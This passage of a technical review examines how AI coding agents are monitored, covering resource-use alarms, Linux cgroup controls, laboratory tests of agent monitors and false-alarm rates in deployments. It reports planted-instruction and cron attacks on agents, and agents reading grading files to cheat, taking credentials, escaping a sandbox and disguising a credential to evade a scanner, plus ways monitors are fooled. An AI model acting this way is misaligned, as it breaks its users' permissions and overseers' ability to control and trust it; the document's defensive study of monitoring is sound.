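Comparing a run with closely matched runs still produces many false alarms. To make their averages more stable, Trivedi and Schmitt discarded runs more than 50% above or below the median for their task, which removed 9.7% of all runs. An alarm with the same threshold would flag up to one ordinary run in ten, or somewhat fewer if it flagged only high use. That estimate is based on ten runs of the same task, which a company will seldom have for comparison.

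A defender could instead raise an alarm only when a run uses more than every earlier run in its group. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest. After n ordinary runs, the chance that the next ordinary run sets a record is

1 / (n + 1),

ignoring ties. With ten earlier runs, the false alarm rate is 9%. Bringing it down to one in 1,000 takes 999 earlier runs. For rare tasks, then, a comparison can help an analyst decide which runs to look at first, but it is not a good reason to stop an agent automatically.

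### The cumulative-sum test

Some overuse is only noticeable because it lasts. Cryptocurrency mining, for example, can keep a processor busy for hours without any single second looking unusual. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, from a maker of statistical software, recommends the cumulative-sum test for small or gradual shifts of this kind. The test adds up how far each measurement exceeds an allowance:

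S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k).

Here x(t) is the measurement at time t, m is the mean in normal operation and k is the slack allowed above it. The sum starts at zero, and an alarm fires when it exceeds a threshold h, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the decision interval. Because the sum can't fall below zero, an hour of sitting idle can't create a negative balance that offsets an agent's later heavy use.

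Let x(t) be processor use in each second, as a percentage of one core. Take m = 13, close to the mean for Haiku, with k = 20 and h = 20,000. The values of k and h are illustrative and don't come from any deployment. The sum rises only when use is above 33%, and the alarm fires when the sum reaches the equivalent of one core fully used for 200 seconds.

| Load | Change in S per second | Result |
|---|---:|---|
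| One core fully busy | +67 | Alarm after about 299 seconds |
| One core busy for ten seconds, then 13% | +67, then −20 | S reaches 670 and is back at zero 34 seconds later |
| 24 cores fully busy | +2,367 | Alarm after 9 seconds |
| A steady 33% of one core | 0 | No alarm |

Compiling a large program on one core for five minutes would trigger the alarm even though it is harmless. So would a ten-second build that uses all 24 cores of a machine like the one in *AgentCgroup*. An agent that alternates 20 seconds of testing on one core with 20 idle seconds would trigger it after about 19 minutes. The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where steady use of a third of a core adds up to about eight core-hours a day without triggering the alarm. A daily budget would cover that case.

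SAS, another maker of statistical software, describes choosing h and k using the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long while the process behaves normally and short after a real shift. A company that samples each of its 1,000 agents once a second collects 86.4 million samples a day. To average only one false alarm a day across the company, it needs an average run length of 86.4 million samples during normal behavior.

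Standard tables of average run lengths generally assume independent samples, but an agent's resource use comes in bursts, so its samples are not independent. A safer method is to replay recordings of ordinary runs with different values of h and k and count the alarms. Confirming such a low rate of false alarms this way would take far more data than *AgentCgroup* has, since all its runs together last about 23 hours, or some 83,000 samples.

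### GPU time and network traffic

An agent can cause GPU use in two places. The first is at the model's provider, where one GPU usually serves many conversations at once. Park and colleagues ran 32 agent sessions on a single GPU and recorded its activity every second. The software typically processed 22 requests at a time while others waited, and the GPU's overall activity could not show how much of it each agent caused. Tokens are the more practical measure of this kind of use.

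Jobs that the agent starts itself are easier to attribute when it has exclusive use of a GPU. DeepSeek's platform, for example, offers both shared and exclusive use. With exclusive use, a monitor can calculate GPU time by multiplying the number of GPUs by how long the agent held them. It should record busy time separately, because a program that holds a GPU without using it still keeps others from working. With shared use, the monitor has to measure each process's use. Many coding tasks need no GPU, so for those tasks the defender can withhold access and treat any attempt to get one as a warning sign. If the user asked the agent to train a model, days of full use may be appropriate.

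Network volume is informative only when the monitor separates traffic by direction and destination. Ordinary downloads can be very large. The container images in *AgentCgroup* were 2.9 to 17.3 GB each. Uploads to the model's provider also add up because the harness resends the conversation. At roughly four bytes per token, ten million input tokens are about 40 MB of text.

A defender who counts uploads to the model's provider, package registries and all other hosts separately can set a low limit for the other hosts. That limit would catch an agent copying out a database but not one sending a private key, which is only a few kilobytes. A rule on opening credentials is more useful for keys than any measure of volume. Restricting which hosts the agent can reach also leaves fewer for the volume alarm to cover. DeepSeek's sandboxes, for example, can allow the Python package registry and block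 the JavaScript one.

### Slowing, freezing and killing a workload

Linux can act on an alarm through the same control groups that supply the measurements. The groups form a tree, and a limit on one group also applies to every group below it. A new process starts in its parent's group and stays there even if the parent exits and the link between them in the process tree is lost. Control groups, like the process tree, miss jobs that the agent schedules through cron, because those jobs start in cron's group, outside the agent's limits.

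| Setting | What Linux does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | Limits processor time in each short period | Slow programs may time out |
| `memory.high` | Slows the processes and reclaims memory, but never kills | Use can still exceed the limit in extreme conditions |
| `memory.max` | Kills a process if memory use cannot be reduced | May leave the rest of a program running but broken |
| `cgroup.freeze` | Stops every process until someone unfreezes the group | The processes keep their memory |
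| `cgroup.kill` | Kills every process in the group and the groups below it | Work that exists only in memory is lost |

Slowing a workload gives the defender time to investigate. Heo recommends `memory.high` as the main control on memory because an outside program can watch the slowed group and decide whether to give it more memory or end it. The *AgentCgroup* prototype automates part of that decision. Zheng and colleagues replayed three recorded workloads at 50 times normal speed on a system with 1,100 MB of memory, though the workloads together needed about 1,233 MB. The kernel killed one of the three when the prototype was off, but all three finished when it was on, because it slowed the two with low priority. The high-priority workload took only 2.8% longer. A sped-up replay can't show how a live agent would respond to slow tools. An agent might, for example, mistake a slow test for a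 failed one and restart it.

Slowing the agent also interferes with the alarm. If a defender responds to the cumulative-sum alarm by limiting the agent to 20% of a core, S falls by 13 every second and returns to zero within about 26 minutes, even though the program is no more legitimate than before. The alarm should therefore stay open until a person closes it.

Freezing a program stops it from using processor time and preserves its memory, which may contain evidence that was never written to disk. Work already sent to a GPU may still finish, though, and outside services may drop their connections to the frozen program. The user also gets no further results until someone decides what to do, so freezing makes most sense when an analyst is available.

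Killing a program on the machine is the surest way to stop it, but also the most disruptive if the alarm was false. In *AgentCgroup*, the harness ran inside the container, so killing the container also destroyed the agent's working conversation. Preparing a new container and starting the harness accounted for 31 to 48% of a run's total time. The agent may also take a different route on the second attempt and fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

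A harness that resends the whole conversation with each request could reload the lost conversation from a trajectory stored on another machine, so Zheng and colleagues' statement that it cannot be saved and restored seems too strong as a general claim. Huang and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed its platform to preserve the state of interrupted runs. However, restoring a conversation does not restore running programs or unsaved files, and the agent may need to be told that they are gone.

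A defender can often avoid killing the harness by putting each tool call in a separate cgroup with its own `memory.max`. If a test suite then exceeds its limit, the kernel kills processes only in that cgroup, so the harness survives and can report the failure to the model. The *AgentCgroup* prototype includes in that report the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller, such as running fewer tests at once.

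These settings affect only the local machine. If the agent has rented cloud servers or started jobs on another company's service, those continue to run and cost money after Linux has killed every local process. The defender has to cancel them with the provider and revoke the credential the agent used to start them.

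## Laboratory tests of agent monitors

Testing on both harmful and harmless runs is the only way to learn how often a monitor's rules and limits catch real misconduct and how often they interrupt ordinary work. Several tests from 2026 count both missed misconduct and false alarms, and their results range from almost perfect to useless, sometimes for the same software with different rules.

### Case studies

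AgentSight, published in August 2025, combines an agent's conversation with its system calls and uses a second model to look for problems. Zheng and colleagues tried it on three cases. In the first, the software project whose documentation led to a hidden instruction, AgentSight merged 521 recorded events into 37. The second model gave this shorter trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. In the second case, the model traced an agent's high resource use to a failed search that the agent kept repeating. In the third, six coding agents worked on one repository. Their trace still had 3,153 events after merging and showed agents waiting for files that others had locked.

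A model can evidently explain what went wrong from such a trace. But we can't calculate a detection or false alarm rate from these cases, because each is a single example with a real problem in it. A second model that found fault with every trace would have done equally well. Zheng and colleagues also ran AgentSight on harmless work to measure its speed, but they do not report whether the second model raised any alarms during those runs.

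AgentLoupe, from October 2026, uses labels that travel with files and processes to trace activity that AgentSight loses track of. Bao and colleagues tested it on two attacks. In the first, cron ran a script an hour after the agent had written it. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and traced the script's outside connection back to the original request. In the second, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a project's guidance file, and a later session followed it when the user asked an ordinary question. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. A second model then reported both attacks, with stated confidence of 0.95 and 0.90. The tests included no harmless cases, so they don't show how reliable those figures are.

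Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would fail in both cases, but they did not test it on either. The argument is convincing for the cron attack, because AgentSight discards events outside the agent's process tree. It is weaker for the planted instruction, because AgentSight can record both sessions, and a second model given both traces might notice the shared file. Bao and colleagues list a direct comparison as future work.

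### How much monitoring slows an agent

Zheng and colleagues timed three workloads three times each, with and without AgentSight. Bao and colleagues ran similar workloads five times each and also tested AgentLoupe with its labels switched off. The table shows how much time each monitor added.

| Workload | AgentSight, first test | AgentSight, second test | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe |
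|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from passing labels around. This added nearly eight percentage points of overhead to compilation, which makes many system calls, but less than three to understanding a repository. Bao and colleagues write that compilation keeps this overhead to a minimum, but their own figures contradict that.

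An agent's running time varies so much that differences this small are hard to trust. Bühler and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task, running each ten times with AgentSpy's monitoring tools and ten times without, and found no significant difference in any of them (p ≥ 0.16). In eight of the 12, the agent was faster with monitoring, which can only be chance. Monitoring may still slow agents down. In one comparison, the median time was 141 seconds with Falco and 107 without, and even that 32% gap was not significant. Bühler and colleagues calculate that confirming the differences they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

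The same problem affects the AgentSight figures. Its 4.9% overhead for writing code is a difference of 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task. If that task's running time varied as much as that of the similar-length task in the AgentSpy test, the standard error of the difference would be about five seconds. A more precise test would replay a fixed list of commands without a model, which removes the largest source of variation. For most users, though, an overhead too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs is acceptable.

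### How alike ordinary runs are

A monitor that compares a run with earlier ones works only if ordinary runs of the same task resemble each other. Bühler and colleagues checked this by running 77 tasks three times with each of three models. They computed the average similarity of the three runs of each task across commands, files and hosts. Then they replaced one or two of the runs with runs of a different task and computed it again. The three runs of one task were more alike than the mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three models, the average similarity was 0.60 for runs of one task and 0.30 for mixed sets.

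All three kinds of resource were useful. Files alone separated the tasks about as well on average as all three combined, but failed for 12 of the 77 tasks with this model, while the combination failed for four. Hosts alone were of little use, because in most tasks the agent contacted only the model's provider.

This comparison was easy because the researchers chose the other task for having the least similar skill documentation. Recognising misconduct within a task is much harder. If an agent checks a bibliography properly but also uploads a private key, the upload adds only a few entries to a long list of commands, files and connections, so the agent's similarity score would hardly change.

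Reading the logs by hand revealed more. The two reviewers inspected 88 combinations of task and model and found six in which the agent had read the files used to grade it. In two, it had run the benchmark's scripted solution instead of working out the answer. All of these cases involved DeepSeek V4 Flash. Tests of the final result could not have revealed them, because cheating produced the right answer.

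### The tampered-skill test

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy's security rules separately, on five attacks from the Skill-Inject benchmark that covered data theft, destruction of data, denial of service, malware and backdoors. The agent did each task five times with a planted instruction to run a malicious script and five times without it. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the runs without the instruction, even though the script was still in the skill's folder.

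The rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out, but this 78% detection rate is misleading because it depends on the mix of attacks. The rules caught every attack of the first four kinds and none of the backdoors, which changed only the Git settings inside the permitted workspace, so a different mix could have given any rate from 0 to 100%. The test also used only one example of each kind, out of the benchmark's 202 pairs of attack and task, so "four out of five categories" means four out of five examples.

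### Zero false alarms in 50 runs

AgentSpy raised no false alarms in 50 runs, but a monitor with a substantial false alarm rate could do the same by luck. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

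For n = 50, the limit is about 5.8%. However, only the 32 runs without an attack could have produced a false alarm, which raises it to 8.9%.

Even the 8.9% limit is too low, because the runs are not independent. They repeat the same five tasks, and a rule that does not fire on a task once will probably not fire when the task is repeated. If repeats added no information, the sample size would be 5 and the limit 45%. Repeated runs differ somewhat, so the right limit is between 8.9% and 45%.

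Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms. Bühler and colleagues had hundreds of ordinary runs from their similarity test but did not report how the security rules would have performed on them. Those runs would have been a harder test, because agents contacted outside hosts in many of the tasks and someone would have had to write suitable allow lists.

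### Larger tests

For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 runs of Claude Code, each in its own container. They saved each run's system calls, trajectory and list of available tools. The attacks reached the agent through tampered tools, poisoned files and web pages, or the user's own request. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

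Two of the attack types are especially relevant to privilege escalation and resource use. The table gives the average AUROC of ten detectors on these two and on a third, in which a tampered tool secretly copied credentials into a log.

| Attack | Trajectory and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading credentials | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Exhausting resources | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
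| Copying credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Detection from the trajectory was little better than guessing for the third type because the trajectory showed neither the reading nor the copying. System calls were less useful than the trajectory for detecting some attacks that worked entirely through text, such as those that used misleading documents the agent retrieved.

Falco's default rules did not help to tell harmful runs from harmless ones, because every run set off at least one of them. The rules are written for servers, and Claude Code's normal behaviour triggers them. AgentSpy used the same Falco engine with its own rules and raised no false alarms, so the problem was the default rules rather than the engine.

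Detectors trained on the recordings did much better. On 1,871 runs that used outside tool servers, a small language model trained on summaries of the system calls caught 98.1% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%. A larger model that had only seen examples in its prompt caught 73.2%, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. When King and colleagues capped false alarms at 5%, the larger model caught 0.7% of attacks, because it had given most of the runs it flagged the same confidence and no threshold could separate harmful runs from harmless ones.

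Features of the laboratory setup may have raised the trained model's score. Its AUROC was 0.92 on attack families it had not trained on, but fell to 0.76 when the researchers hid network addresses and temporary file names during training and testing. For safety, the simulated attacks sent data to addresses reserved for documentation, which a model can learn to recognise and a real attacker would not use. Some of the drop may also reflect the loss of useful evidence, since where data is sent can help identify a real attack.

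One statistical detector also did poorly when the agent changed, scoring only 0.66 on runs from a different model and harness. This was mainly because it relied on the number of temporary files, and Claude Code always creates some while the other harness often creates none. A company that switches harness should therefore retest its monitor, even if the tasks stay the same.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests detection of attacks on the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings. These attacks are harder to detect because the agent also changes those files in ordinary work. Falco caught 43 of 55 attacks but flagged 21 of 60 harmless runs. All 21 were among the 32 harmless runs in which the agent had changed these files, so Falco was mostly detecting change. A detector that looked for unfamiliar sequences of system calls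 caught every attack but flagged 58 of the 60 harmless runs. A decision tree that examined file changes flagged only three harmless runs, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks, of which it caught 15. As with AgentSpy, the harmless runs repeat a smaller number of tasks, in this case 20.

For monitors that read the agent's trajectory, *StepShield* (2026) reports a similar contrast between pattern-matching rules and a model judge. Results can be compared only within each test, because the attacks and the harmless work differ between tests.

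| Test | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bühler and colleagues | AgentSpy's rules on Falco | 14 of 18 | 0 of 32 |
| King and colleagues | Falco's default rules | 100% | 100% |
| King and colleagues | Small trained model | 98.1% | 2.6% |
| King and colleagues | Model judge with examples | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Falco | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| Chen and colleagues | Decision tree | 15 of 55 | 3 of 60 |
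| *StepShield* | Pattern rules | 86% | 78% |
| *StepShield* | Model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% |

### Fixed rules or a second model

Rules work best when a task has clear boundaries. A rule always produces the same result for the same log. AgentSpy also keeps its recordings separate from its analysis, so an investigator can apply a corrected rule to an old run. A model's verdict can change between readings, or when the provider updates the model. One remedy is a majority vote. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of model judges, used three readings by the same model. This triples the cost, and the share of votes gives only two levels of confidence, two out of three or all three.

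Rules also cost almost nothing per run. The price of a model judge depends heavily on the model, and a more expensive one may not be much more accurate. In *AutoRAS* (2026), checking 100 runs on mathematics and general-knowledge questions cost $0.17 with the cheapest model, which was 96.2% accurate, and $4.89 with the most expensive, which was 96.4% accurate. At those prices, checking 10,000 runs a day would cost between $17 and $489 daily, but these were not security checks, and a long coding session would take more tokens to read.

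A simple trained classifier can be a better choice than a model judge for a familiar problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. Classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these claims as the best model judge for the same amount of human review, and ran 3,300 times faster. But these classifiers need labelled examples, which a company may not have for privilege escalation.

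The strongest argument for a model judge is that it can detect harm that nobody has written a rule for. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested rules and model judges on attacks that mostly depended on the meaning of an action. Rules classified 48.1% of the cases correctly, compared with 83.6% to 85.2% for four model judges. King and colleagues' judge also performed best when the agent changed, with an AUROC of 0.998, though its examples had included the same kinds of attack.

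Adding a rule after each missed attack can improve detection, but the new rule may also flag legitimate runs. In *trajectory-judge*, eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of two other types. The researchers then wrote a rule for one of the missed types, in which the agent used the wrong tool. The new rule caught all 50 such faults without flagging any of the clean reference runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by real agents that the original rules had passed, probably because agents can do the same job in a different order.

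*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with human reviewers on 200 cases of agents writing software. The judges agreed well with the reviewers about which files an agent had read, whether it had damaged its environment and whether it had exhausted resources. They did worse at deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through a long log. This weakness matters because checking actions against instructions requires a model, while rules can already handle many questions about files and resources.

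A judge that reads tool output can also read text that an attacker has written to mislead it. Bühler and colleagues raise this objection to model judges but do not test it. The AgentSight and AgentLoupe cases don't test it either, because their planted instructions targeted the agent, not the second model. Rules on system calls avoid this risk because they don't depend on what the text says, although an attacker who knows the rules can look for harmful actions that they permit.

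Giving the judge less text can reduce the exposure. King and colleagues' small model read only counts of system calls and files, network addresses, and the names of temporary files, which leaves little room for persuasion. But it couldn't read the user's request, so it couldn't tell an authorised upload from an unauthorised one.

Rules and judges can also work together. In *AgentTrust*, adding a judge that intervened only when confident reduced missed attacks from 6.1% to 0.9% on 630 actions, while the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. A defender who combines the two should let the judge add alerts but not cancel those from the rules. Text that fools the judge could then hide only attacks that the rules would have missed anyway.

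## False alarms in working deployments

Misconduct is probably far rarer in working deployments than in laboratory tests, so most alerts can be false even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake. Outsiders have checked only some of the published results, most of which come from the companies that built the monitors.

### Snowflake's review of flagged sessions

Snowflake, which sells cloud data storage and analysis, built a detector that looks for dangerous activity in agents' trajectories. It splits long sessions into overlapping pieces and combines the results into one finding per session. The company ran the detector on a saved set of internal data, and reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, looking at the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

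| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Based on these company figures, the detector's precision was 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 unresolved sessions were true positives. Assuming ten minutes per session, the review would have taken about 102 hours, or nearly five hours per confirmed case.

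The detector mainly targets users who direct an agent towards an attack or something else they have no permission to do. Snowflake did not design it as a general detector of agents that exceed their instructions, but the confirmed cases included both kinds of problem. Some were attempts that a control had blocked. Snowflake does not break down the 21 cases, so the detector's precision for privilege escalation alone is unknown.

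Most of the false alarms came from work such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which involves the same steps as an attack. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. To tell this work from an attack, reviewers had to find out who had set the goal, whether the activity stayed within what that person was allowed to do, and whether it had any real effect.

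The review cannot show how many cases the detector missed, because reviewers only examined sessions it had flagged. The detector may have caught 21 of 22 real cases or 21 of 2,000. The false alarm rate is also unknown, since it depends on how many harmless sessions the detector examined. The 561 false alarms would be a rate of 5.6% among 10,000 harmless sessions, but 0.056% among a million. Snowflake warns that the results do not represent accuracy in production.

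To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, reviewers would need to examine a random sample of unflagged sessions. Even if a sample of 300 sessions contained no misconduct, the true share of unflagged sessions with misconduct could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 500 missed cases among 50,000 sessions.

### The base-rate problem

Statisticians call the share of runs that are bad the base rate. If π is the base rate, d the share of bad runs that the monitor detects and f its false alarm rate, then

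precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 10 are bad. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would produce roughly these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Improving detection to 100% would add a single real alert, while halving the false alarm rate would remove about 500 false ones. For real and false alerts to be equally common, the false alarm rate would have to be

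f = 9 / 99,990 ≈ 0.009%,

or about one false alarm in 11,000 harmless runs. AgentSpy's 50 runs without a false alarm are far too few to demonstrate such a rate, which would take about 33,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches both and has a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the rate is one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson acknowledges that his numbers are assumptions, but whenever intrusions are this rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false.

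He also argued that people stop taking an alarm seriously if it is often wrong. From studies of operators in power stations and factories, he inferred that most would lose faith in a system once half its alarms were false. He knew of no such experiments on computer intrusion alarms. Anthropic's study offers some related evidence, since its paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer or security analyst.

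The base rate also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of a monitor. Snowflake cites 98.2% accuracy with fast decision models it wants to use in its next version. In the example above, a monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI looks for misconduct by the agent itself. It has monitored its employees' use of Codex and many of its training runs, and after the Hugging Face intrusion it extended monitoring to all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a second model checks the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs for signs of misconduct, which is a form of chain-of-thought monitoring.

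The monitor assigns each problem to one of 11 categories and gives it a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, the monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests, so every level-4 alert from real work has been a false alarm. This is consistent with the base-rate argument, since level 4 covers the rarest kind of misconduct.

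OpenAI also used the monitor in a simulation, which gives some idea of how many alerts it produces. The company took 54,218 earlier Codex tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each generate a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses.

| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
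| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or higher | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |

These are company figures, and they count the monitor's flags rather than cases that people confirmed. They cover only one turn per task, so they don't show how often the monitor would flag a complete run, and a live system could produce more or fewer alerts.

Some of the flagged cases were clear examples of privilege escalation. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, the user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra was flagged for credential searches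 more often than Sol, even though it received fewer flags overall.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods. The company had paused access to the model after it repeatedly worked around restrictions. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but its benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. After about an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox and made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's use of a credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

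OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, so the new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it grows. If it finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore halts the work until the user responds, which could take many hours if the agent is working overnight.

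OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity. In one miss, however, an agent logged in to its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to log in to other employees' machines. Those failed logins were attempts at privilege escalation, even if they did little damage. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its original misconduct in the reruns, which makes the result harder to interpret.

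OpenAI writes in its July post that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It also reports observing no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The post gives no alert counts, detection delay, or rates of false alarms and misses, so readers cannot judge from it how much the tuning changed false alarms or misses.

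### Classifiers that approve actions

According to Anthropic, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and tends to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model reasons about the action before making a final decision.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, while most actions inside it need no review. The error rates below are the companies' own figures.

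| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% of real overeager actions; 1.8% of artificial data leaks |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4% | 17% of real overeager actions; 5.7% of artificial data leaks |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of artificial overeager actions |

The test cases differ, so the table does not show which company has the better classifier. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% may overstate false alarms, because users sometimes approve requests they should have refused.

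A false alarm rate can also vary widely depending on which actions it includes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven, which is about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

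A classifier that blocks many actions may not be stopping dangerous ones, because the blocks could be false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a blocked action, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if the false alarm rate were 0.4% per action and errors were independent, a harmless session of 26 actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. Most of the blocks at Gusto could therefore be false alarms.

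Classifiers do much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). This is a second-hand account of a test designed to be difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work. Some of the unauthorised actions it allowed never reached the classifier, because auto mode permits certain actions, such as editing files inside the project, without running the classifier.

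Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in Auto-review, which does not see actions that stay inside the sandbox. Testers also misled it into approving commands. A model deliberately hiding its purpose could make a request that looked harmless, so OpenAI recommends other kinds of monitoring alongside Auto-review.

### Staged review

With two stages, a defender can run a fast check on everything and a slower one only on suspicious cases. Anthropic's second stage removes about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the real overeager actions the filter caught. If a second stage did equally well on the 1,009 alerts in the base-rate example, it would leave about 47 false alerts and 8 real ones. Roughly one alert in seven would then be real, instead of one in 112, but the defender would miss one more real case.

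Later stages cannot catch a dangerous action that the fast filter has already allowed, so the filter needs a low rate of missed detections, even if this means many false alarms. The second stage adds delay and computation. Anthropic limits the extra computation by giving both stages nearly the same prompt, which lets the model reuse most of the work from the first stage.

Software failures can also lead to missed cases. If the model crashes or returns an unreadable answer, a poorly designed monitor might record the session as harmless. Snowflake's detector records a failure instead and retries when a retry might help. It also removes sensitive data before a model reads the session, and marks the session as failed if a final scan finds any left. This protects privacy, but the session remains unchecked until someone resolves the problem.

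### Grouping alerts by run

Reviewers can often handle several alerts from one run together. If an agent retries a harmless command ten times and the monitor flags every attempt, the reviewer needs to understand the command only once. Snowflake therefore reports one result per session and keeps links to the original events.

Grouping saves much less work when the false alarms are scattered across runs. Suppose agents complete 100,000 harmless runs of 200 actions each and the monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of actions. If the errors are independent, the monitor will raise about 80,000 false alarms across about 55,000 runs. Grouping them by run reduces the number of cases by less than a third, and more than half of all runs still need a review.

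A reviewer may also find a harmless explanation for the most noticeable alert in a group and overlook a real one among the rest. If the monitor reports only after a run ends, the delay can be very long, since OpenAI expects some models to work for days or weeks. Reporting a provisional result during the run avoids that delay, but the reviewer may have to return to the same case several times.

### Adding task and authorisation context

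Many of Snowflake's false alarms would have been easier to resolve if the reviewer had known at once who owned the task and what that person had authorised. The company now plans to present ownership, authorisation, requested scope and effect as the main evidence before anyone escalates an alert.

OpenAI (2026) describes adding this kind of context to alerts from the security software on its employees' computers. When the software flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent reads the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and any approvals or network blocks. It sends its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or a case to escalate. The triage agent can speed up the review, but it starts only after the alert, so the action may already have done harm.

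Context can also cause missed detections if a model treats a vague request as permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic also tested a version that received the tool calls but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

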